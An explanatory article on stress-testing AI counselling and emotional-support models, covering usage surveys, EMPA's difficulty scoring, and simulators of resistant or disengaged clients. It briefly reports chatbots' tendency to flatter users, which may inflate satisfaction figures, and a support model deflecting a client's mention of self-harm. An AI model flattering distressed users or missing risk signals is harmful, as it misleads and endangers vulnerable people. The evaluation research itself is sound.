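# Stress testing of AI counselling and mental health support models under routine and challenging conditions

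## What support models are for and how their testing developed

A support model is a language model that people use for emotional support, counselling-style conversation or companionship. Some developers build systems specifically for this. *EmoHarbor* (Ye, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the purpose of such systems as recognising what a user feels and offering comfort and help suited to that user over several turns of conversation. Many people also use general chatbots such as ChatGPT or Gemini for support, and in that use these chatbots are support models too.

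Estimates of how many people use chatbots for support vary a lot. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026, and one in ten reported using chatbots for emotional support (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) puts the figure at 19.2% for Americans aged 12 to 21, up from 13.1% a year earlier. The 19.2% represents about 8.2 million people and is roughly the same as the share who had received counselling from a professional (19.8%).

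British figures vary more. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that 33% of 2,028 people had used AI for emotional purposes, including companionship and social interaction, in the past year, though only 4% did so daily. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports a survey of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England, of whom only 2.7% used chatbots for mental health support. Differences in wording probably explain part of the variation. RAND's figure covers advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, which is common in adolescence, while "mental health support" may sound like something for people who are ill.

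In the RAND survey, 92% of the young people who had sought such advice called it somewhat or very helpful, but the researchers caution that this may reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter. And 63% had told nobody they were seeking it. User satisfaction is therefore weak evidence of quality, and often no parent or clinician is in a position to notice a bad reply, so the models need to be tested.

### General models and specially trained ones

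The tests cover both general chatbots and models that developers have trained further for support. Ye and colleagues, for instance, tested three specialised models (SoulChat, PsyChat and MindChat) alongside general ones from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others.

A base model here is a general model as released, before any further training for emotional support. It can already hold a conversation, whereas elsewhere in machine learning "base model" often means a model with no chat training.

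Fine-tuning on examples means training a model further on a specialised set of texts, here support conversations, so that it learns to produce what the supporter wrote at each point. Because the model imitates the examples, it picks up their faults as well as their strengths.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies rather than learning from example answers, a scoring procedure gives each reply a reward, and training makes high-reward replies more likely. This can produce good behaviour that no example contained, but also behaviour that the scoring procedure rewards by mistake.

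### Three kinds of need

A distressed person may want more than comfort from a conversation. *EMPA* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for emotional support, divides a client's needs into three kinds: cognitive needs, to have their situation understood and clarified; affective needs, to have their feelings recognised and eased; and proactive needs, for help towards feeling able to act.

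A woman whose father has moved into a care home might tell a chatbot that she has meant to visit for three weeks but something always comes up, that he didn't know who she was last time, and that she is a terrible daughter. A reply to her cognitive need might be, "I wonder if you're staying away less because you're busy than because you're afraid he won't know you again." A reply to her affective need might be, "Missing him and dreading the visit at the same time sounds exhausting. No wonder it hurts." A reply to her proactive need might be, "Even ten minutes with the photo album would count as a visit, whether or not he remembers your name."

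All three replies are decent, but any of them could be the wrong one. The photo album may feel like a brush-off if she is in tears, and more sympathy won't get her to the care home if she has already had a month of it from friends.

Zhang and colleagues define these kinds of support more strictly than the labels suggest. A strong reply to a cognitive need clarifies or reframes the problem so that the client sees it differently; repeating the facts back to her does not meet the need. A strong reply to an affective need recognises feelings that the client has not put into words, without stock phrases or exaggeration. Proactive support must leave the client more able to act, by affirming her worth, lowering a psychological barrier or changing her motivation, and advice or encouragement alone receives no credit.

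The first two categories come fairly directly from the psychology of empathy, which separates understanding what another person thinks or feels (the cognitive component) from sharing the feeling (the affective component). A standard measure is the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, a self-report questionnaire with four scales. Davis (1983), in *Measuring individual differences in empathy*, gave it to 677 male and 667 female undergraduates. Each scale related differently to social functioning, self-esteem, emotionality and sensitivity to others, which is evidence that empathy has several distinct components.

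Eckerd College's *Interpersonal Reactivity Index* describes four empathy scales of seven items each. Perspective taking is the tendency to adopt other people's point of view, and fantasy is the tendency to imagine oneself in fictional situations. Empathic concern is sympathy and compassion for people who are worse off. Personal distress is discomfort at someone else's extreme distress. Researchers now usually count the first two as cognitive and the last two as emotional.

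The third category is less closely connected to this work. *Empathy at the Gates* (Khalid and Dickert, 2022) describes a motivational component of empathy, an emotional response that creates an urge to foster other people's well-being. It also warns that definitions in the field differ, and that psychologists still disagree about whether compassion is part of empathy or a separate process.

"Proactive" is Zhang and colleagues' own name for their third category. They cite Davis's index as distinguishing a "prosocial" dimension, but none of its four scales has that name. The closest is empathic concern. *Association of a Common Oxytocin Receptor Gene Polymorphism with Self-Reported ‘Empathic Concern’*, a genetics paper that used the index, notes that high scores on that scale are associated with helping behaviour.

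A bigger gap is that the psychological component is the helper's urge to help, while the proactive need is the client's need to become able to act. A friend can be desperate to help and still leave the woman in the example no more able to act. The proactive category is a sensible addition to a test of support, since many people want help with acting, but the psychology of empathy doesn't establish it as it does the other two.

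### From word overlap to live conversation

Early tests compared a model's reply with one that a person had written in the same situation. Heo, Jin and Jo (2026), in *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models*, trace this stage to measures such as BLEU and collections such as EmpatheticDialogues (2019). BLEU comes from machine translation and counts the short runs of words that the two replies share.

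Scoring a reply by the words it shares with a reference makes some sense for translation, where good versions of a sentence tend to resemble each other, but very little for support. The three replies to the woman in the example share almost no phrases, so whichever one served as the reference, the other two would score close to zero. Newer measures compare meanings instead of words, but Ye and colleagues point out that they still depend entirely on the reference reply.

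The natural alternative was to rate each reply on its merits, such as empathy or helpfulness, without a reference. Human raters can do this but are expensive, and judge models increasingly do it instead. A judge model is a language model that scores a support model's replies or whole conversations, usually against written criteria. It is cheap and fast but has its own biases, including a bias towards fluent prose.

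Rating replies one at a time has a flaw that better raters cannot fix. Zhang and colleagues argue that it rewards superficial matching of emotion and treats the strength of emotional language as a measure of its effect. Ten replies in a row like "that sounds so hard" could each get top marks even if the conversation made no progress.

An outside rater may also judge a reply differently from the person who receives it. Ye and colleagues imagine two people who are each told not to be too hard on themselves after a failed presentation. A resilient person might take this as encouragement, while a perfectionist might feel it belittles their sense of responsibility. An outside rater sees an empathetic sentence in both cases.

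Some data support the worry. Ye and colleagues had 50 people talk to five chatbots about their own problems and rate the conversations, then asked four judge models to rate the same 183 transcripts. The correlation between judge and user ratings of whether the replies were appropriate for that person was only 0.10 to 0.36, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It rose only to between 0.33 and 0.44 when the judges also received the user's profile and a simulated account of the user's inner state.

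A third method gives the model more context. The tester cuts off an existing dialogue just before one of the supporter's turns, asks the model for the next reply and scores only that reply. This requires few resources and puts every model in exactly the same situation. But someone else wrote the earlier supporter turns, so the model starts with trust or problems that its own replies did not create. Worse, the dialogue stops before the client can react, so the score does not reflect whether the reply would have made her close the app.

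To see the reaction, the test needs a client who answers back. For a while, researchers used people to play the client. According to Heo and colleagues, evaluators acted out scenarios from ESConv, a 2021 collection of support conversations, and then rated the model on criteria such as how well it had identified the problem. This was closer to a real support conversation, but the scenarios were fixed in advance and the method was too costly to use at scale.

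So researchers gave the role of client to a language model, and by 2026 Heo and colleagues described this as the most prevalent way to evaluate support models. The simulated client gets a profile, which may include a personality, a problem and a way of talking. The client starts the conversation, and the two models take turns until one side stops or they reach the turn limit. A judge model then scores the conversation. In Ye and colleagues' version, a conversation lasts up to 15 exchanges, and the client can leave early by saying goodbye. The system also keeps an updated record of the client's thoughts, feelings and goals, which the support model never sees.

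In August 2026 Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published results from more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users in mental health crises and 77 variants of leading models. No real person in crisis had to take part. Because the same simulated user can talk to every model, differences in the results are easier to attribute to the models than in ordinary use, where conversations vary from person to person.

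Researchers have mostly stopped using reference replies and isolated ratings to find out whether a model can support someone through a conversation. Live simulation has its own weakness, because a language model playing a person in distress tends to be talkative and easy to help. A support model can do well with such clients without ever being tested on someone who shrugs, changes the subject or says that nothing will work.

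### What a stress test measures

A stress test runs the same support model on routine and challenging cases and measures how far its results drop on the challenging ones. Routine cases are of low to medium difficulty by the test's own measure. Challenging cases are harder because the client is more distressed, resists help, discloses little, has severe symptoms or is at risk.

The drop in a model's score from routine to challenging cases is worth measuring because an average can hide it. Suppose two models each average 80 out of 100 on a test with equal numbers of routine and challenging cases. The first scores 82 on the routine cases and 78 on the challenging ones, while the second scores 95 and 65. They would tie on a leaderboard, even though the first is much better with challenging cases, such as clients who are guarded or in danger. A test made up only of routine cases would rank the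 second model higher.

The drop in scores from routine to challenging cases is meaningful only if the rest of the set-up stays the same, including the instructions to the model, the length of the conversations, the judge and the scoring criteria. Otherwise, the lower scores could come from a stricter judge on the challenging cases rather than from the model performing worse.

People also use "stress test" more loosely, for any test that consists mainly of hard cases. A low score on such a test shows that the model fails hard cases, but not that the difficulty caused the failures, because the model might have failed easy cases too. The drop in score from routine to challenging cases can also mislead when scores are near the bottom of the scale. A model that scores 5 on both has a drop of zero but would not be considered robust, so the drop has to be read alongside the routine score.

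## How routine and challenging cases are defined

Whether a model's score drops on challenging cases depends partly on how the tester defines them, since the same client can be hard by one definition and easy by another. In EMPA, a judge model reads the client's profile before the conversation starts and gives a numerical rating of how much the client needs. The size of that rating is the difficulty of the case. Other tests define difficulty by how the client behaves, how severe the symptoms are, or how easy it is to miss a sign of danger.

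### From a real conversation to a test case

EMPA's cases start from real conversations that a professional crowd team collected over long periods. Zhang and colleagues filter out irrelevant and sensitive content. A judge model then identifies the passages where someone needed empathy and records their psychological features in a structured form. If it finds none, the pipeline drops the conversation. People checked the model's output on 200 samples and found it 91% accurate.

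A language model then uses those features to create a new client. It writes a persona card covering the client's character, past and current situation, and a crisis event that explains why the client wants to talk now. "Crisis" here means a turning point in a story and need not involve danger. In the published example, Lin Xiaoyue is a 23-year-old who has quit her job to prepare for a postgraduate entrance exam. She studies from six in the morning until eleven at night, but her mock results have stopped improving. Her crisis event is seeing an elderly professor tend a half-dead gardenia every day. It reminds her of a classmate who spent a term building a star projector that worked for less than a minute, and she feels alone with the risk she has taken.

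The card also sets a priority for each kind of support. Lin's is high for proactive support, medium for affective and low for cognitive, because she already has a study plan and wants a reason to keep going.

The card also gives the client's empathy threshold, which is how good a reply must be before the client accepts it. Lin's threshold is medium, so being told "Hard work always pays off" irritates her, but an awkward reply can still help if she senses that it is sincere. A client with a high threshold is defensive and is written to reject generic comfort.

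In the last stage, the pipeline checks each case against quality criteria, keeps those that pass and labels them by topic. The 91% figure doesn't cover this stage or the writing of the cards. It is decent evidence that the judge can find moments when a real person needed empathy, but it can't show that a real person in Lin's position would react as her card prescribes. Most of the details that make her a particular person probably come from the language model that wrote the card.

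### How the judge turns a card into a number

The judge rates nine indicators, three for each kind of need, from 0 to 3, and has to quote the card to justify any rating above 0. Each step on the scale adds two, three or four points, depending on the indicator.

| Need | Indicators, with the most points each can add | Largest possible deficit |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Complexity of the situation (6), depth of understanding the client wants (6), priority of this need (9) | 21 |
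| Affective | Intensity of the emotion (6), how hidden the emotion is (12), priority of this need (9) | 27 |
| Proactive | Lack of agency (6), how far the client's core values are at stake (12), priority of this need (9) | 27 |

Zhang and colleagues write the deficits as negative numbers because the client starts below a balance point of zero, but only their size matters for difficulty. The cognitive (C), affective (A) and proactive (P) totals together form the client's initial deficit, which has a length of √(C² + A² + P²). The longest possible deficit is about 43.6.

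The two indicators worth up to 12 points are those that Zhang and colleagues think determine whether a supporter can help the client at all. Even a skilled supporter can't address a feeling that the client keeps hidden. Strong emotion alone gets less weight, since it may be easy to respond to if the client expresses it openly. This is reasonable, but the designers set the exact weights by judgement, not by measuring which clients are hard to help.

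The case of the woman who can't bring herself to visit her father in the care home shows how much the weights matter. Suppose the judge gives her a cognitive deficit of 11 and a proactive deficit of 18. For her affective deficit, it gives 4 points for fairly intense emotion and 9 because she most wants comfort. If she also masks her feelings by saying that something always comes up, it adds 8 more, for a total of 21. The length is then √(11² + 21² + 18²), or about 29.8.

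If she were completely open about her feelings, the 8 points would disappear and the length would fall to 24.8. If she buried her feelings so deeply that the supporter had to draw them out, the length would rise to 32.7. If she kept masking her emotion, raising its intensity from the lowest rating to the highest would increase the length only from 27.1 to 31.2. So a high difficulty score in EMPA doesn't necessarily mean that the client is very upset.

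### The difficulty bins

EMPA divides the lengths into four bins, with boundaries at the mean (32.32) and one standard deviation (4.52) below and above it. *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper that used the same test, says these figures describe the full collection, which then had more than 500 client profiles. The collection has since grown to more than 1,000, but *EMPA* gives the same two figures.

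| Difficulty | Length of the initial deficit | Cases in the test | Cases expected in a random 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Below 27.80 | 4 | About 5 |
| Medium | 27.80 to 32.32 | 10 | About 10 |
| Hard | 32.32 to 36.84 | 11 | About 10 |
| Extreme | Above 36.84 | 5 | About 5 |

The woman falls in the easy bin if she is open, the medium bin if she masks her feelings and the hard bin if she buries them. The easy and medium bins contain the 14 routine cases, and the other two contain the 16 challenging ones.

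Under these bins, a client with the largest possible affective deficit and no other unmet need would count as easy, because their length of 27 falls just below the boundary for medium. Someone in overwhelming, deeply buried grief who wanted only comfort would be one example. To count as hard, a client must have substantial deficits of at least two kinds. The length is therefore better at identifying clients with several needs than those with a single severe need.

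*EMPA*'s main text describes the 30 cases as over-sampling hard and extreme ones, and mistakenly gives their share as 86.7%. Hard and extreme cases make up 16 of the 30, or 53%. The 86.7% figure is the share of cases at medium difficulty or above (26 of 30), as *EMPA*'s appendix and *Echo-N1* both report.

The correct figures don't show much over-sampling either. The last column of the table gives the numbers to expect from picking 30 cases at random, if the lengths in the full collection follow a bell curve. These expected numbers are almost the same as those in the test. About 84% of any bell curve lies above the point one standard deviation below its mean, so a share of 86.7% is close to what chance would produce.

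In EMPA, "hard" means harder than the average case in its own collection. The whole collection may still be demanding. The mean length is about three quarters of the maximum, so the average client has many unmet needs. The bins do not compare these clients with people who bring their problems to chatbots.

### What the 30 cases can separate

Zhang and colleagues also balanced the 30 cases by type of need, area of life and client defensiveness. The main need is cognitive in ten cases, affective in ten and proactive in ten. Five cases cover each of six areas of life, such as career, health and personal relationships, and half the clients are defensive.

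The cases are less balanced than they look because difficulty is not spread evenly across the needs. Of the five extreme cases that Zhang and colleagues list in *Echo-N1*, four have a dominant proactive need and none has a dominant cognitive one. This may be partly because the cognitive deficit can't go above 21. If models do worst on challenging proactive cases, part of the reason could be that those cases are more extreme.

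A client's dominant need is also not always the one they most want met. Only two of the ten clients with a dominant proactive need have cards that give proactive support a high priority. Priority is one of three indicators for each need, so a client with little agency and a lot at stake could have a large proactive deficit while mainly wanting comfort.

A more serious problem is that defensive clients and challenging cases are nearly the same group. Of the 15 defensive clients, 14 are in hard or extreme cases and one is in a medium case. Only two of the 16 challenging cases have a receptive client, meaning one with a low or medium threshold. The threshold is not one of the nine indicators, but a defensive client is likely to hide her feelings, and hidden feelings can add as many as 12 points.

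*EMPA* reports results for routine versus challenging cases and for receptive versus defensive clients as separate stresses, but the two overlap so much that they are nearly the same comparison. If a model scores lower on the challenging cases, the cause could be the clients' larger deficits or their rejection of generic comfort, and three cases are too few to tell which. Separating these causes would require more receptive clients with large deficits and more defensive clients with small ones.

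### Difficulty as behaviour

EMPA rates clients as written, before the conversation starts. Difficulty can also be defined by what the client does during the conversation. In *When Seekers Are Hard to Help*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked eight experienced counsellors to play difficult clients and then interviewed them. Yang and colleagues identified six kinds of difficult behaviour from the counsellors' accounts and concluded that the severity of the problem is not enough to define a worst case.

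One test uses 50 client profiles, and a language model plays each client in two ways. In the average version, the model receives only the profile and the client's situation. In the worst-case version, it also receives settings that make the client harder to help, for instance by saying little or rejecting suggestions.

This comparison is cleaner than EMPA's, whose easy and hard cases involve different people with different problems. Here, only the client's behaviour changes. If a model does consistently worse with the second version, the behaviour is the likely reason. The test can reveal a model that rushes to give advice or can't re-engage a client who has stopped cooperating.

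Comparing the two versions can't show how much the underlying problem matters, because Yang and colleagues hand-picked 50 challenging profiles for both. This leaves out clients who have small problems but are very hard to talk to. A client who is difficult in conversation also may not test the model's knowledge of conditions such as severe depression.

### Difficulty as symptom severity

*MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon et al., 2025), a benchmark of simulated therapy conversations, compares patients who have severe symptoms of depression or anxiety with the rest. About half of its 50 simulated patients have severe symptoms. Each patient's profile includes severity along with attributes such as job, sleep and conversational style, and a language model turns these attributes into a life story. For severe cases, the model's instructions require impairment throughout the story, not only at the end,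 when the patient seeks help.

This definition is the closest to ordinary clinical usage, and tests that use it can reveal advice that is sensible in general but wrong for someone who is very unwell. One psychologist who reviewed the conversations objected that a model had given four options to a patient with low energy and severe depression, though a patient with mild symptoms might have found the same list useful.

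In *MindEval*, the severity of a simulated patient's symptoms is a poor guide to whether the patient will resist. The instructions for playing a patient allow for shorter or flatter replies in severe depression, but psychologists found that the patients accepted suggestions and shared very openly, and one called the simulated patient "too easy to work with". So a model could do well on the severe cases without having to persuade a reluctant person to keep talking.

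As in EMPA, the two groups also contain different people. The severe patients may differ from the others in their jobs, families or ways of talking, and with only 50 patients these differences may not average out.

### Difficulty as hidden risk

A case can also be hard because the danger is easy to miss. Nearly any current model will react when a client says she has a plan to end her life, but the same intention is harder to recognise when she mentions that she has put her paperwork in order so that nobody else has to deal with it.

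The counsellors in Yang and colleagues' study saw support models treat indirect or ambiguous signs of danger as ordinary distress, or as a casual way of ending the chat. The simulated clients that the researchers later built don't reproduce this problem. The researchers did not instruct the clients to make high-risk requests because of the safety controls on language models.

Pombal and colleagues also excluded imminent self-harm and other high-risk situations. They scored crisis management in early trials, but the models either responded safely every time or refused to engage, so the score didn't distinguish between them. None of EMPA's nine indicators concerns danger. A good result on the challenging cases in any of these three tests is therefore no evidence that a model would notice a veiled threat of suicide.

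A test that grades cases by how subtly clients express risk can identify models that miss the signs. It also needs harmless remarks that sound similar, because otherwise a model that gave every client a crisis line number would get full marks. Such a test reveals little about how well a model handles the rest of the conversation.

### One client, several difficulties

Different definitions can classify the same patient differently. Dennis, a simulated patient in *MindEval*, is a dental assistant who lives alone. By severity he is a challenging case, because he has severe depressive and anxious symptoms. He wakes at three every night, skips meals and leaves the dishes for days.

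He also shares personal stories and vulnerabilities readily, and becomes guarded only when he senses judgement or when earlier openness has gone badly. He would be fairly easy by the behavioural definition if the model were reasonably kind. Nothing in his life story hints at suicide, so he isn't a case of hidden risk.

His EMPA rating is harder to guess. Openly expressed feelings would add nothing on one of the two most heavily weighted indicators, but he is afraid of losing his job and can't keep up with basic routines, so his proactive deficit could be large. Depending on the other ratings, his case might count as easy or hard.

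Now suppose that Dennis has only mild symptoms but answers every question with "it's fine" and calls each suggestion pointless. He is a routine case if cases are classed by severity, but a challenging one if they are classed by behaviour. If he instead has mild symptoms, is friendly and thanks the model for its help, he is routine by both measures. But suppose he also mentions as he leaves that he has found the cat a permanent new home. Giving away a pet can be a warning sign of suicide, and a model that simply says goodbye may have missed it.

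## Simulated clients who are hard to help

A version of Dennis who answers every question with "it's fine" is hard for a language model to play because of cooperative bias, the tendency of simulated clients to be talkative and easy to help.

### Why simulated clients cooperate

Simulated clients tend to be too easy to help, probably mainly because developers train chat models to give full, clear and polite answers, and these habits persist when the model plays someone who lacks them. *Beyond Compliance* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that telling a model to be difficult produces only superficial difficulty, because the model has seen few examples of real resistance to learn from. Public collections of counselling conversations don't help much, because ethical and privacy screening tends to remove the difficult moments.

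Simulated clients also usually have a profile that describes their troubles, so they can just recite it. Heo and colleagues point out that real people are often unsure what is wrong and don't arrive with a structured explanation.

Liu and colleagues found that clients simulated by Patient-Ψ, which relies on a profile alone, reacted cooperatively 88% of the time in full sessions with a counselling model.

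In a test, for example, the woman who hasn't visited her father in the care home might tell a support model, "I keep meaning to go and see Dad, but something always comes up," and the model might ask what the last visit was like.

If she is cooperative, she says that he called her by her aunt's name, that she cried in the car park, and that she now realises she is staying away because she's afraid it will happen again. The model says, "That sounds really painful. Could you try a shorter visit?" She replies, "That's such a good idea. I feel better already."

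If she is resistant, she answers the same question with "Fine." The model gives the same reply about how painful it sounds, and she says, "I just told you it was fine." More sympathy might end the conversation. If the model instead says, "You did, and I assumed otherwise. Is it mostly a matter of finding the time, then?", she might tell it, "He thought I was the cleaner."

The cooperative client said what had happened, how she felt and why, so the model needed only a stock phrase and an obvious suggestion. The resistant client gave it far less information. The model also had to detect that she had reacted badly to its guess, withdraw the guess, and ask a question she could answer without revealing much.

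A judge model would probably rate the first conversation highly. On Yang and colleagues' mood scale, a conversation earns 4 out of 5 if the client shows signs of relaxing or feeling comforted, and an easily soothed client will show those signs after almost any decent reply. In their tests with average clients, the strongest models got near-perfect scores, which made those models hard to tell apart.

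Heo and colleagues also asked two graduate students in clinical psychology to rate 60 conversations, some with the team's harder simulated clients and some with clients from an earlier, more cooperative simulator. The average rating for each of five support skills was 0.4 to 1.9 points lower with the harder clients, on a five-point scale.

A lower score isn't necessarily more accurate, though. If a simulated client can never feel better, every support model will fail, and the test won't show how the models would do with real people. So a simulator needs evidence that its clients behave as their settings require and that real people behave that way too.

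### Difficult clients from counsellors' experience

Yang and colleagues began with eight counsellors who had met difficult clients. All had doctoral-level training in psychology and at least three years of counselling experience. In a laboratory, each played clients in conversations with three of eight Chinese support models, without knowing which models they were. The counsellors based these characters on clients from their own practice and tried to play a different type each time. An interview of about 45 minutes followed.

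In one of these conversations, a counsellor plays a depressed student who has quarrelled with a boyfriend. The model proposes that they face the problem together, and the student asks how exactly it can help. The model thanks the student for trusting it, and the student replies that there was no trust. Much later, the student mentions self-harm. The model apologises for any discomfort the subject may cause and asks about other ways to relax.

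The conversations and interviews yielded six kinds of difficult behaviour, and the researchers then built a simulator to reproduce most of them.

| Behaviour | What the client does | How the simulator produces it |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk signals | Says things that call for extra caution | Left out |
| Low engagement | Gives minimal or vague replies | Settings for engagement and style of expression |
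| Resistance to support | Rejects or challenges attempts to help | Setting for resistance |
| Limited self-disclosure | Withholds key facts or avoids the central issue | Setting for self-disclosure |
| Emotional dysregulation | Has unstable or intense emotions | Emotion controller |
| Cognitive extremity | Interprets events in rigid, absolute or very negative ways | Emotion controller |

The four settings are instructions in the client's prompt. The emotion controller is a separate step that runs before each of the client's messages. It reads the profile, the conversation so far and the client's previous emotion, then picks the next emotion from a fixed list. It also writes a reason for the change and a short account of what the client is now thinking. The client model, DeepSeek-V3.2, uses all this to write the message. The simulated client can end the conversation if it has had enough support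 or has given up on getting any. Otherwise, the conversation stops after 20 turns.

The client's emotion normally depends on the support model's last reply, and can ease if the reply is useful or worsen if it is empty. But at each turn there is a 0.3 probability that the controller must make the client feel worse. It does this using a five-level scale that runs from neutral or curious, through annoyance, disappointment and anger, to disgust or grief.

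If the draws are independent, a client will average three forced declines in ten turns, with about a 3% chance of having none. The controller is also instructed to attribute each decline to the support model's latest reply, so the simulator can make a client decline after a good reply and then generate a false reason for blaming that reply.

One of the published conversations may show this happening. A man caught between his mother and his wife asks GPT-5.4 what to say to each of them, and it gives him wording for both. He calls the advice concrete and says he'll try it and come back if he needs to. The model encourages him and invites him to report how it went. In his next message, he complains that the model is good with words but nothing will work on his mother. The model's reply gave him no obvious reason to lose heart, though real people do lose heart like this.

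To check that the components work, Yang and colleagues switched them on one at a time and tested SoulChat2.0, a model trained for counselling. Its engagement score, which reflects how willing the client is to keep talking, was 3.66 out of 5 with average clients. The score fell to 3.34 with limited self-disclosure alone, 2.38 with resistance, 2.04 with low engagement, and 1.32 with the emotion controller, which was close to the 1.12 with all components on.

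Each component therefore makes the client harder to help, but the emotion controller accounts for most of the difficulty. This makes the mood improvement scores hard to interpret. With the controller alone, SoulChat2.0's mood score fell from 3.24 to 1.10, partly because the controller requires the client's mood to keep getting worse.

Scores also depend on which model plays the client. With the same worst-case settings, SoulChat2.0 scored 2.62 for empathy when GPT-4o played the client, 2.04 with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 1.68 with the much smaller Qwen3-8B. The smaller models had trouble following long conversations and reacting to the quality of the support. Scores fell from the average case to the worst case with every client model, so the drop isn't specific to DeepSeek, but its size depends partly on the client model.

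The strongest evidence that the simulator is realistic is that its behaviours come from experienced counsellors. Yang and colleagues haven't compared its clients with real ones, and they acknowledge that it may simplify or exaggerate how real clients behave. All of the work was in Chinese, and counselling norms may differ elsewhere.

### A client trained on Reddit conversations

Heo and colleagues trained a model on how people write when they ask strangers for support. They collected 11,066 conversations from large Reddit communities such as r/offmychest and r/mentalhealth, and kept the rough language, hostility and very short replies that other collections often filter out.

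They then described each person who was seeking help by nine features. Six are psychological:

- the main way of coping, such as tackling the problem or avoiding it
- the style of expression, which can be plain, upset or verbose
- the level of resistance
- the level of engagement
- the level of self-disclosure, from surface facts to deep beliefs about oneself
- the mix of positive, neutral and negative reactions to the supporter

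The other three are how long the person's messages typically are, whether the person swears, and how long the conversation lasts. Simple rules extracted these three, while a language model labelled the psychological features.

People checked the psychological labels on 60 conversations. They agreed with the model's labels 84% of the time but with each other only 57% of the time, so even careful readers find some of these features hard to identify.

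The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small general model, to write the client's next message from the profile and the conversation so far. This worked only partly, because a long conversation tends to outweigh a short profile, so a client meant to be guarded could gradually become less guarded.

Their solution was a mixture of experts. Here, an expert is a small add-on that adjusts the model's calculations, and there are four of them. A separate network takes the profile's features, coded as 14 numbers, and gives each expert a weight, with the four weights adding up to 1. If a layer of the fine-tuned model turns an input x into Wx, the layer with experts produces

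Wx + α₁Δ₁(x) + α₂Δ₂(x) + α₃Δ₃(x) + α₄Δ₄(x)

where each Δ is one expert's adjustment and each α is its weight. The network sets the weights once, before the conversation starts, and every layer uses them throughout. The profile therefore keeps its influence however long the conversation gets.

Training also pushed profiles with different features towards different mixes of experts. The experts specialised without being assigned roles. One became most active for open, cooperative people and another for withdrawn people who avoid their problems.

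To test whether the clients followed their profiles, Heo and colleagues had them talk to GPT-5-mini, then labelled the clients' messages the same way as the training data. They compared these labels with the original profiles using macro F1, which scores each level of a feature, counting both misses and false alarms, and then averages the scores. A perfect score is 1.

| Simulated client | Mean macro F1 |
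|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted | 0.319 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted | 0.431 |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on the Reddit data | 0.515 |
| The same model with experts | 0.549 |

Most of the advantage over prompted GPT-5 came from the Reddit data, since fine-tuning without experts already reached 0.515. The experts mattered more for resistance and self-disclosure, which were the hardest features to control. On these, prompted models scored around 0.2, fine-tuning without experts around 0.3, and the version with experts just above 0.4.

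A score of 0.2 is only slightly above the 0.17 that a client would get by behaving the same way whatever its profile required, if the three levels of resistance were equally common. So telling a general model how resistant to be had almost no effect. Even the best version often shows the wrong level of resistance, so a researcher who asks for a highly resistant client can't assume that the test includes one.

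The comparison also favours the trained simulators somewhat. The method that scored them had also produced their training labels, so they may have learned its particular criteria for resistance.

To test realism, three graduate students in clinical psychology compared pairs of conversations that started from the same problem. One client in each pair came from the new simulator and the other from one of three earlier simulators. The students preferred the new client in 69.5% of comparisons on average, ranging from 62% to 80% depending on the earlier simulator and the criterion. This is good evidence that the new clients are more lifelike than the earlier ones. But none of the pairs included a real person, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the simulated clients resemble real ones.

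Many real clients start out guarded and open up as trust grows, but Heo and colleagues treat the features in the profile as constant during a conversation. The profile also includes the mix of positive and negative reactions and the rough length of the conversation. To the extent that the simulated client follows it, some of her response to the support model is decided before the model writes anything.

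Reddit users may also differ from the people a particular chatbot serves. When the researchers applied their labels to transcripts of spoken counselling, the clients were wordier and disclosed less. The researchers suggest adjusting the profiles to suit the intended users, which the nine features make fairly easy. The simulator covers only single conversations, so it can't show whether someone would come back the next day.

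### Resistance with a motive

A simulated client who rejects everything is difficult but not very lifelike. Liu and colleagues use a definition from the counselling literature, in which a client resists by avoiding or reducing the disclosure a counsellor asks for, because disclosing causes discomfort or anxiety. Under this definition, resistance should appear at particular moments and for particular reasons.

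The simulator ResistClient was trained on 1,849 Chinese counselling sessions. DeepSeek-V3.2 first wrote a profile of each client, covering the current problem, older vulnerabilities, recent triggers, what keeps the problem going and what protects the client. It then identified counsellor remarks likely to touch a vulnerability and rewrote the client's responses to them as resistance.

The rewriting covered only that response and up to three turns after it, with at most one main episode of resistance per session. Resistance appears in 1,761 of the sessions. The dataset has five types of resistance (controlling, emotional, defensive, avoidant and compliant) and two types of cooperation. The compliant type presumably covers clients who agree on the surface to avoid going deeper.

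ResistClient reasons in three steps before writing each message. It identifies which parts of the client's profile might cause resistance, infers how the client feels at this point in the conversation, and selects a type of reaction.

For the woman whose father is in care, it might note that she has always been the dependable one in the family, and that the support model has just asked how often she visits. It might decide that she would hear the question as an accusation, become defensive and say, "I do have a job, you know." If the model had asked about her father's health instead, she might have answered openly.

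The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, another small general model, in two stages. It first learned to imitate the rewritten sessions. Counsellors then rated samples of its reasoning and replies, and the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward reasoning that was sensible and replies that matched the chosen reaction.

To test the timing of the resistance, Liu and colleagues replayed the counsellors' lines from the dataset and checked whether each simulator resisted where the dataset's client did. ResistClient reached an F1 of 74.4%, compared with 61.0% for GPT-5.1 with a description of the reaction types and 41.7% for Qwen3-8B without training.

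The prompted models also resisted in this test. Untrained Qwen3-8B resisted more often than ResistClient (45% against 38%), but only 37% of its resistance came at the expected moments, compared with 70% of ResistClient's. A detailed prompt can evidently produce plenty of resistance, but it is much less reliable at producing it when the client would have a reason to resist.

However, the expected moments are an assumption. Another language model inserted resistance at those points by following the researchers' rules, and ResistClient trained on sessions from the same dataset. The result shows that ResistClient learned the theory well, but real clients may not resist when the theory predicts they will.

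Another test used full sessions with SoulChat2.0 as the counsellor. ResistClient's clients reacted cooperatively 61% of the time, compared with 88% for Patient-Ψ's and 62% for those of a method that simply makes its clients unreceptive. Counsellors rated ResistClient as more realistic than this last method (2.39 against 2.01 out of 3) but slightly less faithful to the client's profile (1.75 against 1.83).

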